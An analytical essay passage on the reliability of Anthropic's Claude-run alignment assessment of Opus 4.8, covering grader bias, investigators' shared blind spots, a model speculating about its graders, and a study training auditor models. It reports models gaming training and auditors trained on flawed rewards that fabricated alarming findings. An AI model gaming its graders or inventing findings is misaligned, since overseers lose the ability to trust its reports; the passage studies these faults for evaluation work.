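A model that applies its instructions consistently can still make the same mistake every time. Critics of the Opus 4.8 assessment object that models of the same family tend to reason alike, so their agreement may reflect shared blind spots. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of bad transcripts. If their mistakes are independent, they give the same verdict on 68% of bad transcripts, and both miss only 4%. If they have identical blind spots, they agree on all of them, and both miss 20%. The second pair looks more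 reliable, though it misses five times as many bad transcripts. People can tell the pairs apart only if they learn from another source which transcripts are bad.

Anthropic tested whether graders favour Claude's name. Opus 4.8 had no measurable bias, but Opus 4.7, which screened the training transcripts, had a small one of up to 0.4 points out of ten. Like the Mythos Preview test, this one changes only the label, so it can't detect whether a grader overlooks faults in reasoning that resembles its own.

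Anthropic also compared its two investigators and found no case where switching investigators would have reversed a significant difference between models. This makes it less likely that the results depend on one investigator's quirks. Since both investigators are Claude models, the comparison can't rule out a weakness they share.

The discovery of the grader speculation is better evidence for Anthropic's approach. Opus 4.7 helped uncover an embarrassing trend in a model very similar to itself, so it can detect at least some of the faults in its model family. We don't know how much it missed. People could estimate this by checking a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag, but they would need to check many thousands if missed cases are rare.

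Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of the alignment assessment and gave it access to many of the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview found the draft broadly accurate but pointed out that the assessment included no test specifically for models gaming their training. That gap weakened the claim that speculation about graders hadn't affected behaviour. Anthropic published the criticism and agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

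This shows that a related model can find fault with its developer's work. But Mythos Preview had read what the staff were saying about the model, so some of its criticism may have come from them. Anthropic also had to tell it to avoid discussions of earlier reviews. Without that instruction, it found the previous Claude review, written for Opus 4.7, and produced a very similar one.

Outside testing is a more direct answer to the objection. The UK's AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs both tested Opus 4.8 before release, but their tests were much smaller than Anthropic's and did not replace Opus 4.7's screening of the training transcripts.

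People can also test an automated reviewer on problems they planted. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) used instructions to give target models hidden behaviours, then trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to find those behaviours. Their first two rewards, which scored each investigation separately, both failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established.

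It helped to have a judge compare two investigations of the same target instead of scoring each alone, and to spend half of the training on avoiding false alarms, using targets with nothing to find. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, while the larger Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. The trained auditor also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Because Rosu and Wang knew what they had planted, they could tell a real discovery from an invented one without relying on another model's opinion. The method can't show whether an auditor would find a kind of problem that nobody has thought to plant.
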